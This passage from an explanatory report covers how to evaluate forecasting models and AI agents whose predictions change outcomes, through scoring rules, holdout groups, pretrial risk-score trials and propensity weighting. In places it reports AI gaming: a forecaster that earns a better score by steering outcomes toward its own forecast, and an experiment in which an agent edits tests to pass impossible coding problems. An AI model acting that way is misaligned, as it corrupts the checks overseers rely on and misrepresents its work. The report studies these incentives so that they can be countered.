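The direction of the distortion depends on the kind of influence. Chan also models "reversion", in which a confident forecast makes the event less predictable, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. If the candidate's chance of winning is 90% without a forecast, publishing 90% lowers it to 64%, and the expected error is 0.29. Publishing 70% lowers it to 84%, and the expected error is 0.16. An owner who doesn't know which kind of influence the forecasts have can't simply correct them afterwards.

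**Fines for dishonesty.** Chan suggests, among other remedies, an audit that fines the forecaster according to how far its forecast is from p. In the lending example, a fine of (k/2)(f − p)² lowers the best-scoring forecast from 1.0 to 0.7 if k = 1 and to 0.61 if k = 10. Raising k further brings it closer to 0.6 but never all the way. If the forecaster instead receives fixed pay minus the same fine, its best forecast is 0.6, because it no longer gains from a predictable outcome. However, the auditor needs some independent knowledge of p, and Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose such a fine on an algorithm.

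**Scoring the forecast for the action taken.** A decision scoring rule asks the agent to forecast the result of every available action. The owner then chooses an action with known probabilities and scores only the forecast for that action, dividing the error by the probability of choosing it. For the intensive care patient, if π is the probability of admission, the expected total is

π · (0.25/π) + (1 − π) · (0.0475/(1 − π)) = 0.2975

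This total is the same whatever π is, so the agent can't improve its score by making refusal more likely. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) developed this approach in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*. It requires every action to have some chance of being chosen. If a hospital refused 1% of patients like this one at random, it would refuse ten out of 1,000 and cause about 4.5 deaths. Refusing a smaller percentage would cause fewer deaths, but the score would depend heavily on a few cases with very large weights.

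**Scoring only hidden forecasts.** In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2018) propose hiding some forecasts at random and rewarding the system only for those. In the lending example, the chance of default stays at 0.6 when the forecast is hidden. The honest forecast then has an expected penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for a forecast of 1.0, so the system no longer gains by using its forecast to influence the outcome.

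Scoring only hidden forecasts leaves few scored cases. If the owner hides one forecast in 100, it needs 100,000 forecasts to score 1,000. The method also rewards predictions of what happens when nobody acts on them. That suits the heart attack model, since doctors want to know a patient's risk without the drug, but not a forecast meant to come true after publication. When an agent acts by itself, the owner must also stop it from acting on the hidden forecast.

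*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes rewarding forecasters according to how much better they do than their rivals. Suppose two agents forecast the same borrower's chance of default, the lender acts on the average of their forecasts, and each agent's reward is the other's squared error minus its own. If both say 0.6, both get zero. If one says 1.0 instead, the chance of default rises to 0.7. The agent that said 0.6 is then off by 0.1 and the agent that said 1.0 is off by 0.3, so the second agent gets 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08. In this example, 0.6 is the best choice whatever the rival says, because making the outcome more predictable helps both agents equally.

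This method doesn't require the lender to randomise, but it needs a competent rival. If one agent knows much more than the other about what happens under a particular action, it gains whenever the lender takes that action, so it has a reason to encourage the lender to take it. Two copies of the same model might also make the same mistakes, and then their relative scores would be zero however wrong they were.

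## Keeping some outcomes free of the agent's choices

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed hiding some forecasts at random so that a system can't earn rewards by influencing outcomes. Owners can use the same idea to evaluate an agent by keeping some cases free of its influence and seeing what happens without it. The best way to set these cases aside depends on what the owner wants to know.

| Design | What the owner does | Question it answers |
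|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Records the agent's output for every case but shows it to nobody | Is the forecast right under current practice? |
| Random holdout group | Withholds the agent's output in randomly chosen cases | What does using the agent change? |
| Random action | Chooses the action by lottery | Which action is better, and for whom? |
| Randomised sites | Gives the agent to randomly chosen wards, branches or teams | What does using the agent change when staff learn from it or cases affect one another? |

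### What each design would reveal in one hospital

In the hospital example, 500 patients are at high risk of a heart attack and 500 are at low risk. Without the preventive drug, 40% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group have a heart attack. The drug lowers these rates to 15% and 9%. At first, doctors give it to nobody.

The hospital first runs the software silently, calculating each patient's risk without showing the result to any doctor. Of the high-risk patients, 200 have a heart attack, which is 40% of the group, as the software forecast. These records don't show whether the drug works.

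Next, the hospital lets the agent prescribe for a random half of its patients and keeps the other half as a holdout group. The holdout group has 250 heart attacks per 1,000 patients and the agent's group has 125, so using the agent prevents 125 heart attacks per 1,000 patients. But the hospital still doesn't know whether the agent should treat low-risk patients too, because none of them gets the drug in either half. To find out, it would have to give the drug at random within each risk group, much as some lenders have randomised interest rates. It would learn that treating 100 high-risk patients prevents 25 heart attacks, while treating 100 low-risk patients prevents one.

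A silent run removes the agent's influence on outcomes, but doctors' own decisions still affect them. If doctors had already been giving the drug to half of the high-risk patients, 27.5% of that group would have had heart attacks during the silent run, and a correct forecast of untreated risk would have looked too high. A silent run also doesn't test what people will do with a forecast. The cancer centre's model would have passed a silent run, because the extra deaths came only when the centre acted on its predictions.

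Holdout groups can become less useful over time. Doctors who work with an agent every day may get out of the habit of judging risk themselves. Their decisions in the holdout cases then no longer represent the baseline policy, and the agent looks better than it would if compared with doctors who had never used it.

### A test for whether predictions change outcomes

Before building an agent, an owner may want to know whether predictions affect the outcome at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a simple test for yes-or-no predictions and outcomes:

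1. Give each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by the toss of a coin, and let people respond to it as they normally would.
2. Wait for the outcomes, and make one table of them for each prediction.
3. Use a chi-squared test to check whether the two tables differ by more than chance would explain.

The predictions have to be random because real ones depend on the facts of the case. If a good model predicts that certain patients will die, those patients will die more often than others, even if nobody reads the predictions.

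The chi-squared statistic adds up (O − E)²/E over the four counts in the tables. O is the observed count, and E is the count expected if both groups had the same outcome rate. A value above 3.841 is significant at the usual 5% level. If α₀ and α₁ are the outcome rates after each prediction, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate that the test needs at least this many cases in each group:

N = 3.841 · [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

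For outcome rates of 10% and 12%, this gives 3.841 × 0.3916 / 0.0008, or about 1,880 cases a group. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives about twice as many:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [α₀(1 − α₀) + α₁(1 − α₁)] / (α₀ − α₁)² ≈ 3,840

The two formulas are almost identical apart from the first number. In the first formula, that number is 3.841, which is 1.96 squared. This formula gives the group size at which an observed difference equal to the true one would just reach significance. Chance makes the observed difference smaller than the true one about half the time, so a test with 1,880 cases per group would miss the effect about half the time. The extra 0.84 in the standard formula makes the groups large enough to detect the effect 80% of the time. An owner planning a test should use the larger group size.

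In the researchers' simulations, ten cases per group were enough to tell the two rates apart when they were very different, but even 10,000 were too few when they were nearly equal. They call settings where a given number of cases is too few "regions of indistinguishability". With 10,000 cases per group and an outcome rate of around 10%, the standard formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 1.2 percentage points.

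They also tried the test on records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items on the page at random. They treated an item's position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. The test detected an effect of position in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records. Since an item's position is an action rather than a forecast, this example mainly shows that the statistics work on real data.

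The test can also miss large effects that cancel out. For example, a prediction of default might raise the default rate from 10% to 14% among half of a lender's customers, who get worse terms, and lower it from 10% to 6% among the rest, who get a helpful phone call. Both tables would show a default rate of 10%. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that when effects vary between cases, their test can detect performativity but can't rule it out. They leave delayed outcomes and recording errors to future work, and a lender would have to deal with both.

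### A risk score that a judge saw in half the cases

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran what they describe as the first real-world randomised trial of how an algorithmic risk score affects judges' decisions. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", which is release on a signed promise to return. The assessment is a points formula, much simpler than a modern AI system, but the trial design would work for either.

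As Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, court staff calculated the score in every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The odd-numbered cases were therefore both a holdout group and a silent run. The table gives early results for 1,891 people, a year after each hearing.

| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
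|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 705 (75%) | 705 (74%) |
| Missed a court date | 276 (29%) | 282 (30%) |
| New crime | 264 (28%) | 259 (27%) |
| New violent crime | 49 (5%) | 60 (6%) |

Showing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what happened afterwards. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion using an updated version of the data, in which only 18% of people missed a court date.

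The hidden scores also show that agreement can be misleading. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 75% of cases when the judge saw it, and in 70% when the judge didn't. Without the hidden cases, an evaluator might have credited the score with far more influence than it had. Similarly, the physicians who agreed with 91% of Doctronic's recommended renewals might have renewed most of those prescriptions without seeing the recommendations.

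Ben-Michael and colleagues also found a way to compare the judge's mistakes with and without the score. Court records show when someone the judge released commits a new crime, but not when someone given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Because staff in effect assigned cases at random, the groups with and without the score should contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. The judge either releases such a person or sets unnecessary bail, so if the score raises the share released without a new crime by one percentage point, it must lower the share given unnecessary bail by one point.

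In the 2020 data, the share of defendants released without a new crime was 52.4% with the score hidden and 53.1% with it shown, so unnecessary bail fell by 0.7 points. The share who were released and then committed a crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. The judge's overall error rate fell by just under two percentage points, but with this many cases, chance could easily produce a difference of up to seven points in either direction, so the trial could have missed a moderate improvement.

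The trial included no cases decided by the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done, but they found that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions. Whether that makes the judge better depends on how people weigh unnecessary bail against wrongly releasing someone. For missed court dates, the data clearly favoured the judge only if unnecessary bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then failed to appear. The researchers present these interim results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

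A second trial, in Utah, found a clearer effect on decisions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests in four counties. Judges released 18% of defendants without cash bail when they didn't see the score and 24% when they did. The Utah judges were much harsher than the recommendation, whereas in Wisconsin the recommendation tended to be harsher than the judge when they disagreed. The effect of such a score depends on how judges decide without it. Combining the paper's figures gives a two-year rearrest rate of about 16% without the score and 17% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

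Neither trial randomised bail itself, so the trials don't directly show whether cash bail prevents crime. Imai and colleagues estimate its effects by assuming that their data include everything that influenced the judges' decisions. This assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most places because judges there decided from paper files, which the researchers obtained.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of this literature, concludes that such tools have so far changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. One reason may be that people often make the same decision with or without the advice. If a score changes 6% of decisions, and each change lowers the risk of a new crime by ten percentage points, the overall rate falls by 0.6 points. Detecting a fall from 28% to 27.4% would take about 87,000 cases in each group. An agent that made its own decisions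 and differed from the judge in 30% of cases could lower the rate by three points. A trial could detect that with about 3,400 cases in each group, but it would also expose many more people to the agent's mistakes.

### When staff learn from the agent or cases affect one another

A judge who sees the score in every second case may start to weigh the facts it is based on in the holdout cases too. The score then influences those cases as well. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen, and use only first arrests to make the assumption more credible.

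Nurses could learn from an agent in the same way. If alerts lower the death rate on a ward from 10% to 8%, and the nurses learn to spot half of the problems the alerts flag on their own, the death rate in the holdout group will fall to 9%. The trial will then measure only half of the agent's benefit.

Competition for shared resources can make a trial overstate an agent's benefit. Imagine that 100 patients with an agent and 100 without one compete for the same intensive care beds. Without the agent, 20 patients in each group would die. The agent's alerts get its patients into beds sooner, so 15 of them die, but the other group waits longer and 25 of them die. The agent seems to prevent ten deaths per 100 patients, but the total is still 40 deaths, the same as without it.

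Giving the agent to whole wards or hospitals avoids both problems, as long as staff and patients rarely move between them. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest testing intensive care models this way, in trials that randomly assign units, hospitals or teams. They also note that trials can be expensive and take several years, by which time patients and treatments may have changed enough to make the model out of date.

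Randomising sites also requires more patients, because people treated on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. The usual adjustment multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per site and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between sites. With 200 patients per ward and ρ = 0.01, this factor is about 3. The test for a difference between 10% and 12% would then need about 11,500 patients, or 58 wards, in each group. A bank might have enough branches for this, but a research funder with a single budget has no separate sites to randomise.

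Some hospitals use a "stepped wedge" design, in which every site starts without the system and the sites adopt it at different times, in random order. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol for such a trial at several hospitals. The system predicts cardiac arrest in patients on general wards, and if staff respond well to a prediction, the arrest may not happen. The researchers have not published results. A stepped wedge is easier to accept than a permanent holdout because every site eventually gets the system. But data collected with the system tends to come from later months, so researchers have to separate the system's effect from anything else that changed over time.

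### Random reviews during an AI agent's task

An AI agent may take dozens of actions before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. Randomising who gets the agent would show whether it helps overall, but not which of its actions made the difference. In a November 2026 preprint, *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues randomise at each step instead. In their first experiment, an agent handles orders for simulated customers in the τ-bench Retail benchmark. Whenever the agent proposes to use a tool, such as one that cancels an order, the software has an equal chance of allowing the action or sending it to a reviewer. The reviewer, the language model GPT-6 Luna, can approve the action, replace it or ask the customer for more information.

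From these runs, the researchers estimate three effects on the final result:

- the effect of one review when later reviews remain random
- the effect of one review when no reviews follow
- the gain from a fixed policy, such as reviewing every cancellation, compared with never reviewing anything

Random assignment is enough to estimate the first effect. The other two are harder to estimate because few runs happen to follow the policy in question. With ten random choices, only one run in 1,024 matches any given sequence. The researchers therefore use a statistical model of how a review's effect depends on what has happened so far.

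For an agent based on GPT-5 nano, reviewing order cancellations and item changes made success more likely, while the result for payment changes was inconclusive. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing actions that only looked up information had almost no effect on average, but reviewing account lookups helped. To check the statistical model, the researchers ran nine review policies directly, 456 times each. All nine had an estimated gain under both methods, and in eight cases the direct estimate fell within the model's 95% interval.

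Some of the more specific findings may be due to chance. In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, reviewing a tool that constructs timestamps raised the agent's score by an estimated 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). But the researchers examined 49 overlapping groups of actions without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so a few results like this could appear even if reviews had no effect. They recommend confirming such findings in a new trial.

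In a third experiment, the agent could interfere with how its work was judged. ImpossibleBench includes coding problems with contradictory tests, which an agent can pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. After each failed attempt, Qwen3.5 Flash received either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to edit the tests. The encouraging message raised the rate of detected violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and by 9.4 points after the fifth, when the agent had one attempt left. The effect was also larger when the agent was close to passing.

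All these tasks are short, and the result arrives as soon as the run ends. Each run starts afresh, so an agent's mistake with one customer can't affect another. The method relies on this independence and would fail if several agents sold the same stock, or if customers who got an easy refund told their friends. None of the tasks involved waiting 24 months for an outcome while new versions of the agent took over the case. Sawarni and colleagues note that they used relatively small models on benchmarks that stronger models may already have mastered, and suggest testing frontier agents on longer tasks with more serious consequences.

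### The cost of withholding a useful agent

If an agent helps people, a holdout group deprives some of them of that help. But owners often don't know whether their agent helps. Balcarcel and colleagues criticise the rush to build prognostic models into hospital records because it assumes the models carry no risk. This uncertainty is a good argument for a first trial, but it gets weaker as evidence of benefit accumulates.

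The owner can also randomise only the cases near the agent's threshold, where either action seems about equally good. A lender that refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 12% could hold a lottery for applicants between 11% and 13%. If the predictions are roughly right, neither the lender nor the applicants lose much. The hospital with the ECMO rule could also have learned from such a lottery that better machines could now save some of the patients it refused. But once retraining had cut these patients' predicted survival from 9% to 0%, the lottery would have excluded them because they were no longer near the threshold.

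Another reply is to make the holdout group no larger than its purpose requires. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) study holdout groups that provide clean data for retraining. Their main example is a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin helps to prevent. Doctors would decide on treatment for women in the holdout group without using the score, and developers would train the next version on those women's outcomes, which the score would not have influenced.

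A larger holdout group deprives more women of the score but makes the next version more accurate for everyone else. Suppose there are 100,000 patients. Each one held out adds 0.01 expected cases of illness, and a score trained on n patients causes an extra 1/n cases for each person who uses it. The total cost is

0.01n + (100,000 − n)/n

Holding out 500 patients leads to 204 extra cases, nearly all because the score is inaccurate. Holding out 20,000 also leads to 204 extra cases, nearly all in the holdout group. The best size is about 3,200, which leads to 62 extra cases.

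Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total cost of this approach need grow no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the size of the population. At that rate, a population eight times as large would have about four times the total cost and half the cost per person. If a hospital instead uses a method that leaves a lasting error in the score, the total cost grows in proportion to N. They conclude that not having a holdout group is often unethical, because everyone then gets the less accurate score. This is a strong argument for the population as a whole, but it may not persuade a woman in the holdout group, who is worse off so that later patients can benefit.

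The best held-out group size for retraining may be too small for evaluation. If 10% of the 3,200 held-out patients became ill, compared with 9% of the other 96,800, a statistical test would detect the difference slightly less than half the time.

Stopping early can limit the harm if one group is clearly doing better. Evaluators need stronger evidence than usual to stop early, because checking the data five times at the usual 5% level raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. Early stopping works well when outcomes arrive within days. But if a lender enrols 1,000 borrowers a month for a year and counts defaults 24 months after each borrower enrols, the first results will arrive a year after it has enrolled all 12,000.

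### Decisions that nobody should randomise

None of these replies justifies withdrawing life support by lottery. A smaller trial or an early stop would reduce the number of deaths, but the researchers would still have caused the rest. Continuing treatment by lottery would also be wrong if the patient would have refused it. Yet mistaken forecasts of death are hardest to detect in these cases.

Randomly giving people more care is easier to defend. A hospital with empty intensive care beds could admit some of the patients its agent would have refused, provided they agreed, and see how many survived. When the beds are full, each of these admissions takes a place from someone else. Suppose intensive care would raise that person's chance of survival by 45 percentage points, while the agent predicts it would raise the refused patient's chance by five. If the prediction is right, 100 such swaps would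 lead to 40 more deaths, but the hospital can't check the prediction without making some of them.

Randomising the agent's advice instead of the treatment, as in the Wisconsin trial, helps only if doctors sometimes overrule the advice. If they always follow it, the lottery still decides who gets the bed. For decisions like these, evaluators have to rely on differences in treatment that arose without a lottery. For example, Korean hospitals withdraw life support less often than some other hospitals.

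## Estimating what would have happened without the decision

When evaluators can't randomise a decision, they have to use records of decisions that people or software didn't make at random. They can sometimes estimate from these records what would have happened under a different decision, but they need assumptions in place of randomisation, and the data usually can't show whether those assumptions are true.

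### Giving more weight to the rarer cases

Inverse propensity weighting lets a patient who went untreated stand in for similar patients who got treatment. To estimate the average outcome if all n cases had received action a, the evaluator calculates

average Y(a) ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ 1{Aᵢ = a} · Yᵢ / p(a | xᵢ)

Here 1{Aᵢ = a} is 1 if case i received action a and 0 otherwise, and p(a | xᵢ) is the propensity of that action given the facts xᵢ. For example, an untreated patient who had a 20% chance of going untreated counts five times.

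In the earlier readmission example, the system flagged 100 patients, and clinicians booked follow-ups mostly for the riskier ones. The patients without a follow-up give this calculation:

| Risk without a follow-up | Patients flagged | No follow-up | Readmitted | Weight | Weighted readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| 40% | 50 | 40 | 16 | 1.25 | 20 |

The weighted total is 60 readmissions per 100 patients, which is the true positive predictive value. Without weights, the figure was 48%.

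The method requires overlap, and it requires that no unrecorded fact influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose the riskier patients were those who lived alone, and the clinicians knew this but the hospital didn't record it. All 100 patients then look alike in the data. Half of them went without a follow-up, so each of those gets a weight of 2, and the weighted estimate is 48%, the same as the unweighted one.

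Weak overlap makes the estimate unstable. If clinicians book follow-ups for 49 of the 50 riskier patients, the remaining patient represents all 50. The estimate is then 70% if that patient returns to hospital and 20% if not. If they book follow-ups for all 50, the data include no riskier patients without a follow-up to weight.

### Why consistent agents are hard to check

An agent with a strict threshold leaves no overlap, so its records alone can't separate the effect of its decisions from the effect of the facts they depend on. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found exceptions that don't require randomness, but these rely on assumptions about the shape of the effects. For example, if a borrower's income has a linear effect on default and the agent's forecast is a curved function of income, any curve in the default rate must come from the forecast. But if income itself has a curved effect,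 the evaluator will wrongly attribute that curve to the agent.

Hidden outcomes raise the same difficulty. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a decision-maker who observes an outcome only when a case's score reaches a threshold. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection often fail with such data, even when the records contain every relevant fact. Corrections that give some known outcomes extra weight fail under a strict threshold because no outcomes below it are known.

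When people make the final decision, overlap shrinks as they come to trust the agent. Suppose an agent recommends treating 1,000 high-risk patients, 60% of whom would have the event if untreated. If doctors follow the advice 90% of the time, 100 patients go untreated, and the estimate of that 60% rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. At 99%, only 10 go untreated, and the standard error rises to about 15 points. Feng and colleagues note that a more accurate algorithm makes violations of overlap more likely.

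### Whether a language model can supply the propensities

Agents built on language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions. A doctor may notice something about a patient that never enters the file, but the actions of an agent working alone can depend only on its input and on chance. If the owner saves the whole input, including search results and the agent's own notes, the second condition holds by design, and overlap is the main remaining problem.

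The owner can log the probability of each action or estimate it afterwards by repeatedly rerunning the agent on the saved input. If the agent approves a loan application in 20 of 200 reruns, the propensity of approval is about 10%. Counting actions is practical because many texts can lead to the same action and, as *OTROPE* (2026) notes, commercial services often don't reveal how likely each text was.

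The rerun must use the same agent in the same situation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may change a model without notice and keep its name. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), which replays the decisions of language model agents, requires faithful logs of selection probabilities and a snapshot that reproduces the environment exactly.

A model's output may vary even when its owner sets the "temperature" to zero so that it always picks the most likely next word. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches, whose size can change how the calculation runs. This variation works as random assignment only if it is unrelated to the cases. On a hospital's busiest nights, both the batches and the patients' conditions may differ from those on other nights.

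Engineers can also remove the variation in a model's outputs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got identical outputs from the model Qwen3-8B in 1,000 runs, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. Rerunning an agent built this way would only confirm that it has no overlap.

The probabilities can change slightly between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found significant variation for words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible variation near 0 or 1. The variation probably matters little for weighting. If a true propensity of 0.50 is logged as 0.45, the weight is 2.2 instead of 2.

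A more serious limit is that, for most cases, an agent may make the same decision almost every time it is run. If it refuses one kind of patient in all 1,000 reruns, its chance of admitting such a patient is probably below 0.3%, and the records will contain few or no such admissions.

Rerunning the agent also recovers only its part of the decision. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) points out that facts about users can affect both which model they choose and how they judge its output. Similarly, if nurses send the agent only difficult cases or overrule some of its choices, the evaluator needs the probabilities of those decisions too.

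Running a new version of an agent on old inputs doesn't show how its decisions would have turned out. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) suggests evaluating a language model by generating new responses and scoring them with a calibrated automatic judge, because generating text takes little compute. But if the new version approves a loan that was never made, there is no repayment to score.

If nobody logged the probability of each action, an evaluator can estimate it from past actions. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) did this for an AI health coach. The estimates were off by an average of about 16 percentage points for the coach's choice of tool and 5 points for its style. Estimating a 20% probability as 10% doubles an action's weight from 5 to 10. The researchers evaluated one turn at a time and did not claim an unbiased estimate of long-term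 value.

### Correcting the scores of an alert system

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction for systems that warn hospital staff of a bad event. The preprint, from June 2026, asks how well the alerts would have matched the events that would have happened without the system. The correction needs one extra number, the system's effect on the overall event rate:

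CE = event rate with the system − event rate without it

If the system prevents events, CE is negative. The corrected scores are

positive predictive value = P(event | alert) − CE / P(alert)

sensitivity = 1 − P(event | no alert) · P(no alert) / [P(event) − CE]

Suppose 20% of patients trigger an alert, and 15% of these patients and 5% of the rest have the event. The overall rate is 7%, and the system has lowered it from 9%. The system has therefore prevented 20 events per 1,000 patients, and the correction assigns all 20 to the patients with alerts.

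| | As recorded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Events among 200 patients with an alert | 30 | 50 |
| Events among 800 patients without one | 40 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | 43% | 56% |
| Negative predictive value | 95% | 95% |

The arithmetic is simple, but someone has to find out that the system lowered the rate by 2 points. A comparison with the previous year would also pick up every other change in the hospital. Ansari and colleagues instead calculate the figure from the treatment that the alerts lead to:

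CE = (effect on patients treated now × share treated now) − (effect on patients treated before × share treated before)

If the treatment lowers a patient's risk by 20 points, and the share of patients who get it rises from 10% to 20%, CE is −4 + 2 = −2 points. The evaluator can estimate the treatment effect by applying inverse propensity weighting to records from before the system was introduced, when doctors still treated similar patients differently. This avoids the loss of overlap, as long as the treatment works as well now as it did then.

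Any error in the treatment effect carries over to the corrected scores. If the true effect is 15 points instead of 20, the system prevented 15 events per 1,000 patients, and the corrected predictive value should be 22.5%, not 25%. In general, if the error is the same before and after deployment, it shifts the predictive value by

error in the treatment effect × increase in the share treated / share with an alert

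The correction may be wrong even when the treatment is scarce, which is when Ansari and colleagues infer it is safest. If intensive care is always full, a system can't change how many people get a bed, so the increase is zero. But it can still change who gets one, and that may change the error. If 10% of patients get a bed and the error differs by 5 points between the old and new groups, the predictive value is again off by 2.5 points.

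The researchers first showed how large the problem can be by altering the records of a published hospital model. They relabeled untreated patients with alerts as treated and removed some of their bad outcomes. As they made treatment more frequent and effective, the model's AUC appeared to fall from 0.86 to 0.24, although its predictions stayed the same.

They then simulated a million patients and 100 clinicians. When the alerts raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the recorded sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the recorded predictive value by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values. But in every scenario, the simulated clinicians gave no weight to information that only they had. The simulation therefore confirms the formulas only under that condition, which is the one most likely to fail in a real hospital.

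No amount of hospital data can prove that this condition holds. The correction also assumes that the system changes care only for patients with alerts. If staff take the absence of an alert as reassurance and neglect some of the other 800 patients, the negative predictive value is wrong too. The method covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, so it can't yet handle an agent that updates its forecast every hour.

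### Detecting a decline while people act on the forecasts

Hospitals also need to know when a model that used to work has stopped working. Feng and colleagues compared ways to detect this for the readmission model, using a control chart that adds up errors over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. They considered three criteria:

| Criterion | What should raise an alarm | Needs overlap |
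|---|---|---|
| Average performance | Predictive values fall too low across all patients | Yes |
| Subgroup performance | Predictive values fall too low in a group chosen in advance | Yes |
| Overconfidence | Predicted risks are too extreme for some kind of patient | No |

For each criterion, they used data from clinicians who chose freely whether to book a follow-up and from a lottery with known probabilities. When clinicians choose freely, the first two criteria also require a preliminary study of how clinicians respond to the model.

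In the simulations, patients' true risks changed suddenly after 500 patients. A naive monitor, which ignored how clinicians responded to the forecasts, raised the alarm first when the change affected everyone but was among the slowest in other settings. Its early alarm was partly due to a drop in predictive value that had already occurred when clinicians began acting on the forecasts. Of the methods that accounted for the clinicians' response, the overconfidence check was consistently the most likely to detect the fault.

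Randomised data revealed some faults sooner and others later. The simulated clinicians left most patients without a follow-up, whereas the lottery gave more patients one. Faults in the forecasts for patients with follow-ups were therefore found faster, but faults in the forecasts for patients without them took longer to find, because there were fewer such patients. An owner who suspects a particular fault should collect data on the action it concerns.

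Feng and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence check, with clinicians choosing freely, is a reasonable choice for this model. It still requires that no unrecorded fact affects both the follow-up and readmission. It doesn't need overlap, but it can't check a forecast for an action that nobody takes. If an agent always treats high-risk patients, its forecast of their untreated risk could be badly wrong and the check would never detect it.

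### Estimating a new system's effect before its outcomes arrive

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, study the "deployment effect", the average outcome with a system minus the average without it. They prove that ordinary records from before deployment can't reveal this effect without further assumptions. But an evaluator can estimate it if the system affects outcomes only through something measurable in advance, such as the doctor's choice of treatment:

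1. From existing records, estimate the outcome for each kind of patient under each treatment.
2. Show a doctor the system's prediction for new patients and record which treatment the doctor would choose. A second doctor, who hasn't seen the prediction, decides on the actual care.
3. Apply the outcome rates from step 1 to the intended treatments from step 2.

In the heart attack example, 40% of high-risk patients have a heart attack without the preventive drug and 15% with it. If doctors now treat half of these patients, the rate is 27.5%. If doctors who see the prediction would treat 90%, the expected rate is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 40% = 17.5%, so the hospital can calculate a deployment effect of −10 percentage points before it acts on any predictions.

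While the system is in use, doctors can also record their intended treatment before seeing the prediction. This gives an estimate of the baseline policy without switching the system off. For an agent that acts alone, step 2 is easier still, because the owner can run the agent silently and save its choices.

This method works only if the records in step 1 include, for each kind of patient, some who received each treatment the new system would lead to. The records must include every factor that affects both treatment and outcome. Doctors may also treat real patients differently from how they say they would.

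Boeken and colleagues' simulated example seems to break the first of these requirements. They report a pre-deployment estimate that a system would lower the average rate of a bad outcome by about 0.47. But as they describe the example, nobody receives the protective action until the system is in use, so the earlier records can't show how well the action works. The estimate must depend on something else, such as prior knowledge of the action's effect.

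### Cases on either side of a threshold

A strict threshold rules out propensity weighting, but evaluators can still compare cases just above and just below it, as Bol and colleagues did with Dutch grant applicants. In a regression discontinuity design, the evaluator fits a line to the outcomes on each side and measures the gap between the lines at the threshold.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used this design to evaluate a dropout warning system. The system predicted each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, then added and subtracted about 0.03 to get a range. It labelled students "high risk" if their whole range was below a cut-off of 0.785, "low risk" if the whole range was above it, and "moderate risk" otherwise. The state recommended that schools deal with the high-risk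 students first.

A useful warning should make its own prediction less likely to come true, since the extra help should make a student more likely to graduate. The researchers had predictions and outcomes for about 215,000 students, but they could estimate the effect of a label only from students near a boundary between labels.

| Change of label | Students compared | Change in on-time graduation | 95% interval |
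|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

Farina and Perdomo cite a jump in graduation at the cut-off, but these intervals don't rule out that the labels had no effect. The study would have needed about four times as many students near the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4.8 points.

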